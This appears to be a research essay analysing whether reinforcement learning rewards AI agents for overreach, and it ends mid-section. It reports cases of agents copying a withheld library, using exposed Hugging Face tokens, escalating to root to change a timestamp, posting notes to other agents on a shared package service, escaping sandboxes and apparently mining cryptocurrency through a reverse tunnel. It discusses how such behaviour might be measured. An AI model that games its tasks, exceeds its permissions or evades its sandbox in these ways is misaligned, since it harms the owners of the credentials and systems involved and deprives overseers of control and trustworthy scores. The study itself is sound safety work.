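Like Turner and colleagues, Tarsney then considers an agent with randomly drawn goals, and he finds that it is more likely than not to choose the situation with more power. He quotes an objection that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow made about a similar notion of power: if "power" means an ability that requires no sacrifice and helps with one's ends, it is obviously worth having, and the claim is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the result also shows when an agent would make a sacrifice or take a risk for more power. He concedes that his definition rarely applies exactly, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

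Older writing on AI risk often groups information with power. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes gaining unauthorised "sources of information" among many examples of power-seeking, alongside hacking and getting extra computing resources. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) predicts that AI agents will try to observe even what others consider secret. Hibbard distinguishes information, which comes into the agent, from control, which goes out from it, but thinks the incentives for the two mirror each other.

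The opposing view is that an agent reading permitted material gains no lasting control over anything. It learns which fix is right, applies it, and can do nothing afterwards that it couldn't do before. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) is not about coding agents, but its definitions support this distinction between information and control. The paper draws a decision problem as a diagram whose arrows show what causes what. A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by seeing it before deciding. An instrumental control incentive, meaning a reason to influence a variable as a means to reward, can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through that variable to the reward.

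Their examples show the difference between an incentive to know something and an incentive to change it. A program that predicts students' grades benefits from knowing which high school an applicant attended, but its prediction can't change the school. A program that recommends posts can change its users' opinions, which affect how often they click, so it may have an incentive to manipulate those opinions. The cause of a bug is like the high school, because the agent benefits from knowing it but has no incentive to change it, while a test file that the agent can overwrite is more like the users' opinions.

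The distinction is less clear when the agent chooses whether to look. Everitt and colleagues analyse a single decision, whereas an agent first decides whether to open a file and later decides what to write. The first decision affects what the agent knows, which in turn affects the reward, so by their criterion the agent can have an incentive to control its own knowledge. This control is weak, since the knowledge disappears when the rollout ends, but it means the formal line isn't exactly where those who defend a difference in kind would want it. Their criteria also can't compare the strength of two incentives.

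The argument for a difference of degree seems better as an account of what training rewards, because an outcome reward gives the same credit to an agent that found the answer in a permitted log and one that found it in a withheld file. But Tarsney's definition is too broad to show which cases are worrying, since it counts opening a project's instructions as a gain in power. In the narrower sense, power-seeking means gaining or keeping the means to many different ends, beyond what the present task needs. That includes collecting passwords in case they are useful later, but not reading a log to fix the bug it describes.

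### Five questions to ask about a search

Most cases fall between those two, and it helps to ask five questions about what the agent obtained:

- Was it allowed to have it?
- Is it useful only for this task?
- Will it still be useful after the task ends?
- Does it open access to anything else?
- Does taking it cost anyone else something?

Whether the agent was allowed to have the information determines whether it overreached. The next three questions concern power, which an agent can gain without breaking a rule, for instance if its task supplies a password that also opens other systems. Harm to others matters separately because an agent can cause it without gaining power. Copying a solution may give an agent no capability it can use later but still mislead a developer about what its model can do.

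| What the agent obtains | Allowed? | Useful only for this task? | Outlasts the task? | Opens further access? | Costs others something? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project files | Yes | Mostly | No | Rarely | No |
| Version history containing the later fix | Often unclear | Yes | No | No | Can make the score misleading |
| A stored password | Only if the task covers its use | No | Yes, until someone changes it | Yes | Exposes its owner |
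| A hidden reference program | No | Mostly | No, if the sandbox resets | Not by itself | Makes the score misleading |
| Another agent's answers | No, if agents are meant to work alone | The answers are, but the channel isn't | Yes, on a shared service | Sometimes | Misleading scores, and load on the service |

The rows don't form a simple scale. The hidden reference program is more clearly forbidden than the version history, yet it gives the agent little that it could use elsewhere. A stored password may be in an ordinary project file that the agent is allowed to read, yet it gives the most further access of any row.

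Version history is the hardest to judge. It is the stored record of changes to a program, and good programmers consult it to find out why a line of code is there. Many coding tasks start from a repository as it stood before somebody fixed a real bug. If the person preparing the task forgot to remove the later changes, the record still contains the fix. An agent that finds it has used a normal tool as intended, but has also avoided the work the task was meant to train. In real work, it would be sensible to check whether someone had already fixed the bug. Without an instruction about later changes, it's doubtful that the agent has exceeded its scope.

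### The library an agent copied

The clearest reported case of training rewarding an agent for taking withheld information comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident. A training task asked an agent to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent could submit inputs to the hidden library and check whether its own version gave matching outputs, but it exploited a vulnerability in the setup to access the library and copied it into its submission. The copy earned a positive reward, and OpenAI says training then reinforced the behaviour.

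OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, quotes what the agent wrote while working. The agent wondered about a "grading integrity issue", asked itself whether taking the package was allowed, and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." OpenAI says the agent raised this question before acting, but the quoted words refer to the package as already taken. Either way, the agent continued without answering it.

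If OpenAI's training method credits whole rollouts, as GRPO does, the reward reinforced that sentence along with the theft. An agent trained on enough such successes might get better at dismissing its doubts, or stop writing them down because they never affect the result. One case can't show that either happened, but either would make later overreach harder to detect in an agent's written reasoning.

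The task had already asked the agent to find out about the library. The agent could learn a little from each comparison of outputs and everything from the full code, so copying the code served the same purpose as the permitted comparisons, taken to its extreme. This fits the view that the two acts differ in degree. Judged by the five questions, however, the copied code was forbidden, useful for little else, and gone after the task if the sandbox reset. It gave the agent an answer but very little power. The agent's method might carry over, since searching a testing setup for weaknesses works elsewhere too.

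The case also suggests that at least this agent's behaviour was broader than the narrow-habit view implies. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the comparison tool was broken, and although the task may have been difficult, there was a permitted way to do it. An agent that had learned only to react to failed tools would have had no reason to seek out the library.

OpenAI doesn't report how other attempts at the same task scored, so outsiders can't tell how much the copying raised the expected reward. It probably raised it a good deal, because an exact copy should match the original on any input, while a library rebuilt from sample outputs can fail on inputs the agent never tried.

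### How answer-finding changed over training

OpenAI looked for similar behaviour by having models review agents' written reasoning from earlier training. It found that "cheating" had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The copied library was an unusually elaborate case, since the great majority of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in version history.

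The shorter account describes a rise in more complex cheating during one of these runs. Most of it involved searching for hidden files or the code that scored the task, inspecting network or system settings, and testing the limits of the tools provided. OpenAI says training reinforced this behaviour, and that this may have contributed to the model's use of similar techniques in later cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reported that training "may have inadvertently reinforced" some of the behaviour behind the incident.

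Reinforcement would produce a rise during training, but the rise could have other causes. Models improve as they train, and a better model finds more of what is available. The mix of tasks may also change. OpenAI adjusted its review with hindsight to catch more behaviour like that in the incident, which should make the counts more complete but doesn't explain the trend. A more direct test would repeat part of the training with the answers removed from websites and version history and check whether the searching still increased. OpenAI describes no such comparison. The rising rate and the known instances in which the behaviour earned reward are together decent evidence for reinforcement, but they fall well short of measuring its effect.

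All of this is also OpenAI's own account. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, sent three researchers to work at the company for a total of six days and took no payment. But they concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, and the earlier incidents from training were outside their scope.

OpenAI adds that finding "hidden efficiencies and shortcuts" can often be what developers want from an intelligent agent, which makes it difficult to draw a boundary during training. This is a fair point about version history, because a customer who asks for a bug fix would be pleased to learn that one already exists, and an agent trained never to look would be worse at its job. The point is much weaker for the copied library, where the task withheld the original and the agent had to break through a barrier to reach it. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was closer to the version-history case,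 so a count of all the cheating combines behaviour that developers should discourage with behaviour they may only need to keep away from certain tasks.

### Notes for other agents

An agent can also get information by asking for it. The agents in OpenAI's sandboxes were mostly meant to work alone, but many could reach the same internal service, Artifactory, which supplied software packages. The shared login details OpenAI had given them for fetching those packages also let them write files that other agents could read.

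OpenAI says an agent first wrote a file there on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, the agent with the unreachable linked files left another by accident during a failed attempt to get online. The first deliberate message came on 12 May, from an agent that needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note naming the file and adding "upload if found!", though it had written that the idea would "likely" not work. From the next day, other agents exploring the service found such notes and added their own, and the collection grew into what OpenAI calls a message board.

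The agent that wrote the first message risked little. A note takes only a turn or two, and if no permitted route can complete a task, even a one-in-a-hundred chance of a reply is better than nothing. So far, the value of information in an unsolvable task is enough to explain the behavior.

It is less obvious why any agent would answer, since the group-relative rule gives the helper no credit for another attempt's success. OpenAI says the behaviour carried over from training in which agents could use an official tool to work together and cooperation was rewarded. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion had been trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. OpenAI also says that the notes often began as external memory, with no reader in mind, until another agent found one and realised that other agents were present.

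Exchange offers another way around the problem of credit. OpenAI illustrated the messages it saw with an invented one, in which an agent gives the answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. An agent that offers something useful may be more likely to get a reply, and when the two agents are working on different tasks, neither loses by helping the other. The illustration doesn't show whether real exchanges raised either agent's reward, but OpenAI does say that training reinforced the use of improvised channels.

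Over one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply from a low level. OpenAI calls these cases rare and plots them on an enlarged scale. One would expect roughly this pattern if reward were driving the change, because a message containing a needed answer can turn a failure into a success, while a stray note doesn't improve any agent's score. But an improving model would also have more worth sharing, and again no comparison run separates the two explanations.

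Judged by the five questions, the notes are more troubling than the copied library, even though writing them took no break-in. The library gave one agent the answer to one task, while the board remained after the tasks ended and was useful for many others. By 26 May, agents were relying partly on information from it to reach the internet. Some agents in the July 2026 intrusion began gathering access, information and credentials for the group without considering whether this helped with their own tasks. This is much closer to power-seeking in the narrower sense than searching for one missing file.

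### Exposed credentials

On 13 May, an agent in the same training experiment needed the missing protein file and, unlike the agent in the spreadsheet task, had internet access. It searched public sources for the file's name and contents and found nothing. It then guessed that the task might have come from Hugging Face and looked there using a token that belonged to one of the site's users. A token is a string of characters that works like a password, and someone had already exposed this one publicly.

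On 26 May, agents in separate research found six more exposed tokens. They used the tokens to create a Hugging Face repository and run a small program there that gave them another route to the internet. That evening, agents submitted access requests for two restricted benchmark datasets. Such requests are the normal way to ask for restricted data, but it's doubtful that a training task gave them any reason to ask for these datasets. OpenAI has found no evidence that these events were connected to the July intrusion.

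In these cases, the agents first looked for a file, then for access that would let them search further. OpenAI does not mention any reward for using the tokens in its account of these two days. The cases show that agents will try this during training when a search fails, as the general argument requires, but they don't show whether training reinforced it. The agent that needed the protein file might have found it with the token. An outcome reward would then have reinforced the login just as it did the earlier searches.

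An agent hardly oversteps by noticing an access token that someone has left on a public page, but using the token would exceed its permissions, because the owner's mistake doesn't extend the owner's permissions to whoever finds it. OpenAI now says it is developing training environments to teach models to stay within their permissions even after they discover exposed credentials. An agent trained that way would still read the page, and would have to recognise that the token belongs to someone else.

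## Permissions: when extra access is the task and when it is a way round it

An access token is a piece of information, but it is valuable because of what it lets its holder do. Privilege escalation means gaining more permissions on a computer system than its owner granted. Penetration testers do this for a living with the owner's consent, but it is usually a crime without that consent. Similarly, some designers of training environments ask for privilege escalation and reward it on purpose, while in other environments the agent resorts to it because its tools can't finish the job.

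### Training an agent to become root

On Linux, the operating system that most servers run, an account called root can read and change almost everything. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a small open model, Qwen3 4B, to gain root access from an ordinary account. Each rollout starts on a fresh virtual system with a weakness planted in its configuration. The agent has 20 rounds to find and use the weakness, where a round is one response from the model plus the commands it issues. It succeeds if it reads a random secret stored in a file that only root can read. Ten generators, each covering one family of weaknesses, vary the usernames, passwords and file locations so that memorising them doesn't help.

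Normann and colleagues trained their model in two stages. They first trained it to imitate 2,000 successful transcripts from a stronger model that had solved many of these environments, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already succeeds occasionally. They then used reinforcement learning with eight rollouts per environment and compared four rewards. The simplest gives +1 for reaching root and −1 otherwise. The second adds a bonus of almost one point at most for needing few rounds, the third instead adds a bonus of at most 0.1 for using little computing time, and the fourth adds both bonuses. Only successful rollouts can earn a bonus, and the only penalty, for invalid tool calls, is 0.05, so every success scores higher than every failure.

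After imitation learning alone, the agent gained root access within 20 rounds in 76% of runs on held-out environments, which came from the same ten families as the training environments but differed in their details. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 87% and 90%, and then the gains shrank.

| Reward | Best held-out success | Held-out success after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Root only | 88% | 83% |
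| Root, plus bonus for few rounds | 90% | 75% |
| Root, plus bonus for low computing time | 90% | 87% |
| Root, plus both bonuses | 87% | 79% |

Each figure in the table comes from 100 runs, so the differences in the middle column mean little. Each best result is also the highest of ten checkpoints, so some decline from it is likely by chance. A fall from 90% to 75% is probably too large to be chance alone. Success on the training environments stayed high throughout, which suggests that the agents were overfitting to those environments.

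Normann and colleagues suspect that the bonus for using few rounds taught agents a shortcut. Agents trained with it often tried familiar exploits in the first round, before seeing any evidence that these would work. The size of the bonus may explain why it did more harm than the one for computing time. Once all eight attempts at a task succeed, they earn the same root-only reward, but a bonus of up to one point still favours those that took fewer rounds.

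These environments literally reward acquiring permissions, since a rollout earns +1 for reaching root. This is not overreach, however, because the designers asked for root and supplied a machine to get it on.

### How one could tell a skill from an inclination

Normann and colleagues measured how well an agent can gain root access when told to. Their experiment could not have detected a general disposition to acquire permissions, meaning a tendency to seek root access unasked, because every instruction asked for root and every machine offered a way to get it. They say they did not measure whether the agent stops when a machine has no weakness to exploit.

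Their overall success rates can give a misleading impression of how well the training transfers. On a separate benchmark of 12 scenarios, the original model succeeded within 20 rounds in 40.8% of runs, the imitation-trained model in 79.2%, and the final agent in 93.3%. All eight of the final agent's failures came in the only scenario whose family the researchers had deliberately withheld from training, where it succeeded in two of ten runs.

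In the failed runs, the agent noticed the access that should have led to root on the target machine and kept trying until it ran out of rounds. These failures therefore don't show that the effect of training was narrow and fairly harmless. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, solved the same scenario ten times out of ten without any of this training, so the small agent probably lacked background knowledge. Training could make an agent try to get root in more scenarios than it knows how to succeed in.

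A better test would keep the machines and their planted weaknesses but change the assignment to something an ordinary account can do, such as summarising a log. The researchers would count how often the agent still tried to gain root access, comparing the original model with the model after imitation and after reinforcement learning. If the count rose only after reinforcement learning, that would be the likely cause. A harder version would make the log unreadable to the ordinary account, to see whether the agent reports the problem or works around it. The result would also need to be repeated outside Linux, such as in an office program with restricted folders, to show that it is general.

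The comparison would be fairly easy to run. Normann and colleagues left the model's own weights unchanged and trained a small add-on to it. They have released their models and code, so anyone could run the same log task with and without the add-on.

Even if the small agent passed this test, deliberately training a larger model to escalate privileges could still matter. A developer may train one model on cybersecurity, coding and office tasks together. The cybersecurity tasks teach it how to escalate privileges, and an office task with a missing tool gives it a reason to. The general argument for overreach depends on attempts sometimes succeeding, and an agent that has practised becoming root will succeed more often. How much this contributed to the cases below is conjecture.

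### The post with the wrong time

The best evidence of an unintended reward for gaining permissions comes from a trivial office task in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. OpenAI asked an agent in training to publish a post on a social media site that ran inside the sandbox, with the post's "updated" time reading noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment widely and discovered that its browser was running with root privileges. It used these to give itself root access, changed the time and received a positive reward.

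Outsiders can't tell how often an honest attempt would have passed in the case of the copied software library, but here they can make a good estimate from the task itself. An agent that kept to the interface could succeed only if the verifier accepted a wrong time or the sandbox's clock happened to show the right one. The permitted route therefore had almost no chance of success, and root access added nearly all of the reward. No other reported case meets the strict definition of a rewarded action so well, though OpenAI gives no scores for other attempts at the task. If OpenAI compares attempts by the group-relative rule, and this was the only success in a group of eight, the rollout would have received the advantage of +2.65 from the earlier example.

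The use of root does not clearly show that the agent overstepped. The instructions made the time a requirement, and OpenAI quotes no rule against using root. Somebody had configured the browser to have its privileges. Some designers routinely give agents such access, as Lv and colleagues did when they put the administrator password in their agent's instructions. Tu and Tu's measure of excess access might not count this access as excessive, since it counts only access beyond what the task requires, and this task required more than the interface gave. But their measure assumes that the task works and that somebody has set a sensible level of access for it. A broken task may require access that nobody would have agreed to.

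The case against the agent is stronger, though. It changed the system to give itself rights it did not start with, and the interface was a fairly clear sign of how OpenAI meant it to do the job. An employee who had to backdate a post and found that the website didn't allow it would be expected to report the problem before taking over the server. OpenAI classes the behaviour as out of scope, which seems right. Still, this agent had less warning than the one that copied the library, because that agent's task explicitly withheld what it copied.

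Root access also gives an agent more power than a stolen answer does. This agent could have altered almost anything on the machine, although the only use OpenAI reports is changing the time. The access presumably ended when the sandbox reset. If OpenAI's method credits whole rollouts, the reward strengthened both the wide search and the escalation, in a context where the interface had just proved inadequate. As with other overreach on broken tasks, we can't tell from the rollout whether the agent was learning a narrow habit or a broad aim.

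### The spreadsheet with unreachable links

On 8 May 2026, another agent in training met the same kind of dead end. OpenAI had asked it to complete a spreadsheet whose instructions referred to several files on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access. After reasoning about the problem for a long time, the agent tried and failed to reach the outside world by exploiting the internal package service, one of the few tools it had.

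OpenAI doesn't mention a reward in this case, and there may not have been one. If the verifier needed the contents of the linked files, every attempt at the task probably failed, so training would have neither encouraged nor discouraged the attempted break-in. The case supports the claim that agents try to get extra access when their permitted tools can't complete a task, but not the claim that training rewards them for it.

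The two agents behaved in much the same way, and differed mainly in the systems around them. One had a browser with far too many privileges, while the other used a service that blocked its attempt. By 26 May, other agents were reaching the internet through that same service. If the spreadsheet task had come up again at the end of the month, a similar attempt might well have succeeded and earned a reward.

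The larger gains in permissions at OpenAI came later, in evaluations, which measure a model rather than train it. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that ask for a working exploit of a given program, gained administrator rights over the package service. One agent used them to create an account on the service that would persist after its task. On 9 July, two agents separately gained root on the machine that hosted their sandboxes.

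In ExploitGym, a single rollout can contain both intended and unintended escalation. The task is to break into the assigned program, but an agent can overreach by using overlapping skills to break into the package service. A lasting administrator account is closer to power-seeking than anything in the timestamp case, because it could serve many later purposes. But the scores from these evaluations were not training rewards, so the events show what the agents were inclined to do after training, not what training had rewarded.

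Before the July intrusion, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the intrusion, 93% were among those 198, which made an unsolved task almost 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, and discussing a task is not the same as gaining access. Still, the pattern fits agents that look beyond their sandbox when they get stuck better than agents that gather access whatever they are doing.

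### The rise in probing during training

In its review of past training, OpenAI also tracked "out-of-bounds infrastructure probing", attempts to explore or exploit parts of the environment that the task did not cover. The rate of these attempts rose over part of one training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible for the July intrusion. OpenAI says the behaviour was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. It tries to repair the affected tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration errors and the scale of training make it hard to catch them all.

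Some coverage has overstated this finding. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls the occasional rewards the mechanism that turns a long breakout into a learned habit. OpenAI says only that reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did later.

The measure also covers much more than permissions. An agent counts as probing whether it only looks at its network settings or makes itself root. Searching and inspecting made up most of the rise, which also appeared in the evidence on information. The rate could therefore have gone up without any increase in privilege escalation.

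A more serious gap is that OpenAI has not published how often rollouts with probing earned a reward, compared with rollouts on the same tasks without it. The timestamp case shows that some rollouts with probing were rewarded, but whether training strengthened probing overall depends on that comparison, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an agent attempts a broken task eight times and probes in four of the attempts. Only one attempt succeeds, and it is one of the four that probed. Under the group-relative rule, the probing attempts get an average advantage of +0.38 and the others −0.38, so training strengthens probing even though it failed three times out of four. Suppose also that on a working task, probing uses up turns, so two of the four probing attempts succeed, compared with three of the four others. The averages are then −0.26 for probing and +0.26 for the rest.

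Any large training run is likely to contain both broken and working tasks. Probing should increase if broken tasks dominate and decrease if working tasks do. Because training strengthens an action in the context where it occurred, probing could also become more common after an error message and less common elsewhere, which an overall rate would hide. OpenAI could probably work out which of these happened, since its training scores show which rollouts succeeded and its reviews covered millions of rollouts.

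OpenAI describes no control run here either, so other explanations remain open. Tools may have failed more often later in the run, which would have made agents probe more even if they had learned nothing. Later rollouts may also have probed more because they had read other agents' notes, rather than because training had changed the model. The model behind the intrusion trained while the message board on the package service was in use, and the notes there included ways of getting around the sandbox.

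The events of July suggest, though not strongly, that the notes don't explain everything. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, which cleared the notes from the board, but by 8 July agents had found a new way to leave messages and had internet access again. Either the model had retained something from training or a capable agent could easily rediscover the method. Working out how much of the behaviour comes from reinforcement learning requires a different kind of comparison.

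OpenAI examined this run because it fed into a model that had caused an incident. Probing may have risen just as much in runs that led to no incident. If so, the rise would explain less about the intrusion but would suggest a more widespread problem in training. This retrospective count also has no outside check, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not cover training.

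### Developers' reviews of training rollouts

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a safety report released with the model in May 2025, had already included a review of behaviour during reinforcement learning. Such reviews can show that the agent exceeded its permissions, that doing so worked, and that the rollout earned a reward. Only the third fact connects the behaviour to what training reinforces, and the timestamp case is valuable because OpenAI reports all three.

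In a July 2026 post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI said it had paused the internal deployment of a new model after several incidents. It had worked to reduce the model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission while pursuing a user's goal. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts.

This suggests an explanation that has little to do with rewards for access. An agent that has forgotten a restriction by its fortieth turn may act just like one that has learned that restrictions don't affect the score. Repeating the restriction shortly before the decisive step would help to tell the two apart, since a reminder should correct forgetting but would do less against a learned habit. This test would not help with the timestamp task, where the agent may never have had an explicit restriction to forget.

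Later reports from OpenAI describe similar attempts to get out of a sandbox. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) describes a training run in September in which a model reached the internet through a gap in the network controls. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Detecting overreach does not by itself stop training from rewarding it, because a successful rollout will still be reinforced if it receives its ordinary score. If the developer discards the rollout, the model learns nothing from it. Only a penalty would teach the model to avoid the behaviour.

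In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that an internal research model had tried to reach the internet after its sandbox's own connection failed. In the spreadsheet case, OpenAI had not given the sandbox internet access, but that agent also looked for a way online. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company has been tightening its sandboxes, which should reduce the number of such attempts that succeed.

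OpenAI is also reviewing rollouts during training. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained by reinforcement learning that involves tools. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models, though this varies considerably between workloads. A developer that monitors this way can record, for the same rollout, whether the agent exceeded its permissions and what reward it received. It could then publish the comparison missing from the August report, task by task, and separate the agents that only looked at a system's settings from those that gained root.

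## Compute and money

Root access to a machine includes the use of its processors, so an agent that gains permissions often gains compute as well. Developers give agents compute freely, unlike permissions. An agent might use the compute it was granted, for instance by reasoning for longer. It might also take compute that nobody granted, such as a second server, or seek money or accounts that could buy more.

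The evidence is much weaker for compute and money than for information and permissions. OpenAI reported that the copied library and the changed timestamp both earned positive rewards, but no developer appears to have reported a positive reward for an agent that took compute or money.

### Granted, taken and bought

An outcome reward usually ignores how much compute an attempt used. Suppose one more round of checking raises the chance that a bug fix passes its tests from 60% to 65%, and doubles the processing. Training favours the extra round, because the five points count and the processing doesn't. Agents should therefore learn to use more of what they have whenever it helps, up to the limits of the harness. None of this is overreach. (Whether longer reasoning changes how agents treat other limits is a separate question.)

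The same applies to sub-agents, copies or other models to which an agent may hand part of its work. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by Weixun Wang and co-authors, describes how teams linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME, a coding agent with 30 billion parameters. ROME's harness lets the main agent call a sub-agent as it would any other tool. A rollout earns a positive reward only if it passes all the unit tests, and the training method then divides it into chunks, each typically ending in a tool call:

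credit for a chunk = γ^d × final reward

Here d is the number of chunks from this one to the end, and γ is a discount rate of at most 1. If γ were 0.95, a choice that led to success four chunks later would get 81% of the reward, and one that led to success 19 chunks later would get 38%. The rule favours routes with fewer chunks, however much compute each chunk uses. If a call to a sub-agent counts as one chunk, as the definitions suggest, an agent can shorten its route by giving a long job to a sub-agent. Training might then encourage heavy delegation, though this is only an inference from the formula.

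Taking somebody else's compute helps an agent when it has too little for its task. Suppose an agent has an hour to train a small model to a target accuracy. It succeeds in one in four attempts using only its own processor, and in three in four if it also uses somebody else's. If four of eight attempts use the second processor and success follows these rates, the group-relative rule gives those four an average advantage of +0.5 and the other four an average of −0.5, so the environment rewards taking the extra compute.

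Few coding tasks are like this. ROME's reasoning runs on servers separate from the sandbox, so a faster sandbox would speed up the programs the agent runs without improving its reasoning. An agent may also want another machine because of where that machine is on the network. OpenAI's agents used somebody else's compute when they ran a small program on Hugging Face using exposed tokens, but they wanted a route to the internet.

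Money affects the score less directly than compute does. The agent has to get it, spend it on something useful and use the purchase, all before the verifier runs. If each step worked half the time, the plan would work one time in eight. In a sealed sandbox, there is nothing to buy. An outcome reward also doesn't count any balance left at the end, so the agent has no reason to save. The exceptions are tasks where buying or earning is the assignment. For example, Wang and colleagues built a simulated shop in which the agent's task is to search for products and buy them.

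### The mining at Alibaba

In the best-known case of an agent apparently taking compute, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from a research team's training servers. They included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital currency by doing large amounts of calculation. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or a break-in, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. They write that they found in the logs that the agent was "proactively initiating" the tool calls that led to the traffic.

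In the most striking instance, the agent had opened a reverse tunnel, a connection from inside a network that lets an outside computer in. The researchers also found that GPUs they had set aside for the project were mining cryptocurrency, which took compute away from training. They don't say how many episodes there were, how much cryptocurrency was mined, or how an agent in a sandbox was able to use those GPUs.

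The researchers say that no prompt asked for tunnelling or mining and that the tasks did not require either. For reinforcement learning, the team chose about 2,000 moderately difficult tasks from some 60,000 candidates. Each task had a written assignment, a fixed software environment, and unit tests that the team uploaded only at scoring time.

It isn't entirely clear that ROME was the model responsible. *Let It Flow* refers to "RL traces" and "iterative RL optimization", which suggests the mining happened during reinforcement learning. But it describes the incident in a section about assembling data, and the researchers used the safety examples they made in response for later training, both by imitation and by reinforcement. Stronger models, including Claude and a much larger Qwen model, produced example rollouts for ROME to learn from. If one of those models did the mining, ROME's rewards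 did not cause the behavior.

### Whether any reward followed

Wang and colleagues call the mining and the tunnel "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". The phrase is ambiguous because an agent takes an instrumental action to reach a goal, while a side effect need not serve any goal. Some journalists used the first meaning. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) says the agent apparently decided that more compute and money would help it complete its tasks. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case to "convergent instrumental goals". The researchers themselves do not attribute such a plan to the agent or quote any of its reasoning.

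The instrumental reading fits poorly with how ROME was trained. The researchers say the rollout stage in agent training may last hundreds of seconds. In that time, the agent would have had to mine a useful amount of currency, spend it and benefit from the purchase. Mining also uses compute, so an agent that needed more processing for its task would have done better to run the task on the GPUs directly. The team had also filtered out tasks that relied on unstable outside services, which probably left few where a purchase or an outside connection could make the tests pass.

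Mining may still have coincided with reward if an agent mined in the background while it fixed a bug. ROME's method weights each rollout by its own reward instead of comparing it with a group, but if mining made no difference to success, the effects of training on it should still roughly cancel out, as with the idle look into an unrelated folder. A rare action can become more common by luck without the environment rewarding it.

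In their account of the incident, the researchers don't report the rewards for the episodes involved, so outsiders can't compare pass rates with and without mining. Their claim that reinforcement learning produced the behaviour therefore rests on its timing, which is itself uncertain.

### Other explanations

Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* attributes the behaviour to exploration, in which reinforcement learning encourages a model to try different actions. But setting up a miner takes several specific commands that a language model would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

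Exploration therefore needs help from a second explanation, that the agent was repeating patterns from text. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that ROME's training data may have covered mining. That seems likely, since the data included about a million code repositories and terminal sessions from developer forums. Tunnels are also a common tool for reaching machines behind a firewall. (The same article says the behaviour did not appear in the training stage, which is hard to reconcile with alerts from the training servers.)

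The most serious rival explanation is that an outsider compromised the system. In the LessWrong discussion *sfv's shortform*, a commenter asked why the agent wasn't simply installing a malicious software package. The commenter argued that a reverse tunnel is almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud but very useful to an intruder looking for chances to mine. An infected package would also explain the timing, because the mining would start exactly when the agent was running code and recur whenever a task called for that package.

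The researchers' best answer is that they had the logs. An infected package is a poor explanation if the logs show the agent writing the mining command itself, but a good one if they show only an installation followed by suspicious traffic. The phrase "tool calls that led to" the traffic could describe either case. heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the researchers ruled out any manipulation, including prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an agent reads. In their own account, the researchers claim only that the task prompts didn't ask for the behaviour, and an injected instruction could have come from a file or a web page.

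| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Mining was a means to complete the task | Reasoning that links it to the task, and higher pass rates with mining than without |
| Exploration, with some reinforcement by luck | Mining among many other useless actions, with no effect on pass rates |
| A pattern learned from text | Similar behaviour on the same tasks before reinforcement learning |
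| An infected package or an intruder | Mining that starts with a particular package or login, and a stranger's wallet |

Checking the wallet might be the quickest way to help tell whether an intruder or the coding agent was responsible. Mining requires a wallet to receive the currency, and a tunnel requires a computer that somebody runs at the far end. An intruder would have arranged both beforehand, whereas a coding agent would have needed to find or create them during its task. Even without releasing the full logs, Alibaba could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the commands and who owns the outside address.

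The paper appeared in December 2025 but drew wide attention only in March 2026, after Alexander Long, who runs the AI company Pluralis, posted the passage on X. The team has said little in public. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to its questions. The Block, which also approached Wang, got no immediate response either, and none of them seem to have replied since. So far, the case is decent evidence that GPUs were mining while an agent ran code, weaker evidence that the agent chose to mine, and almost no evidence that a reward taught it to.

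### Money for a phone number

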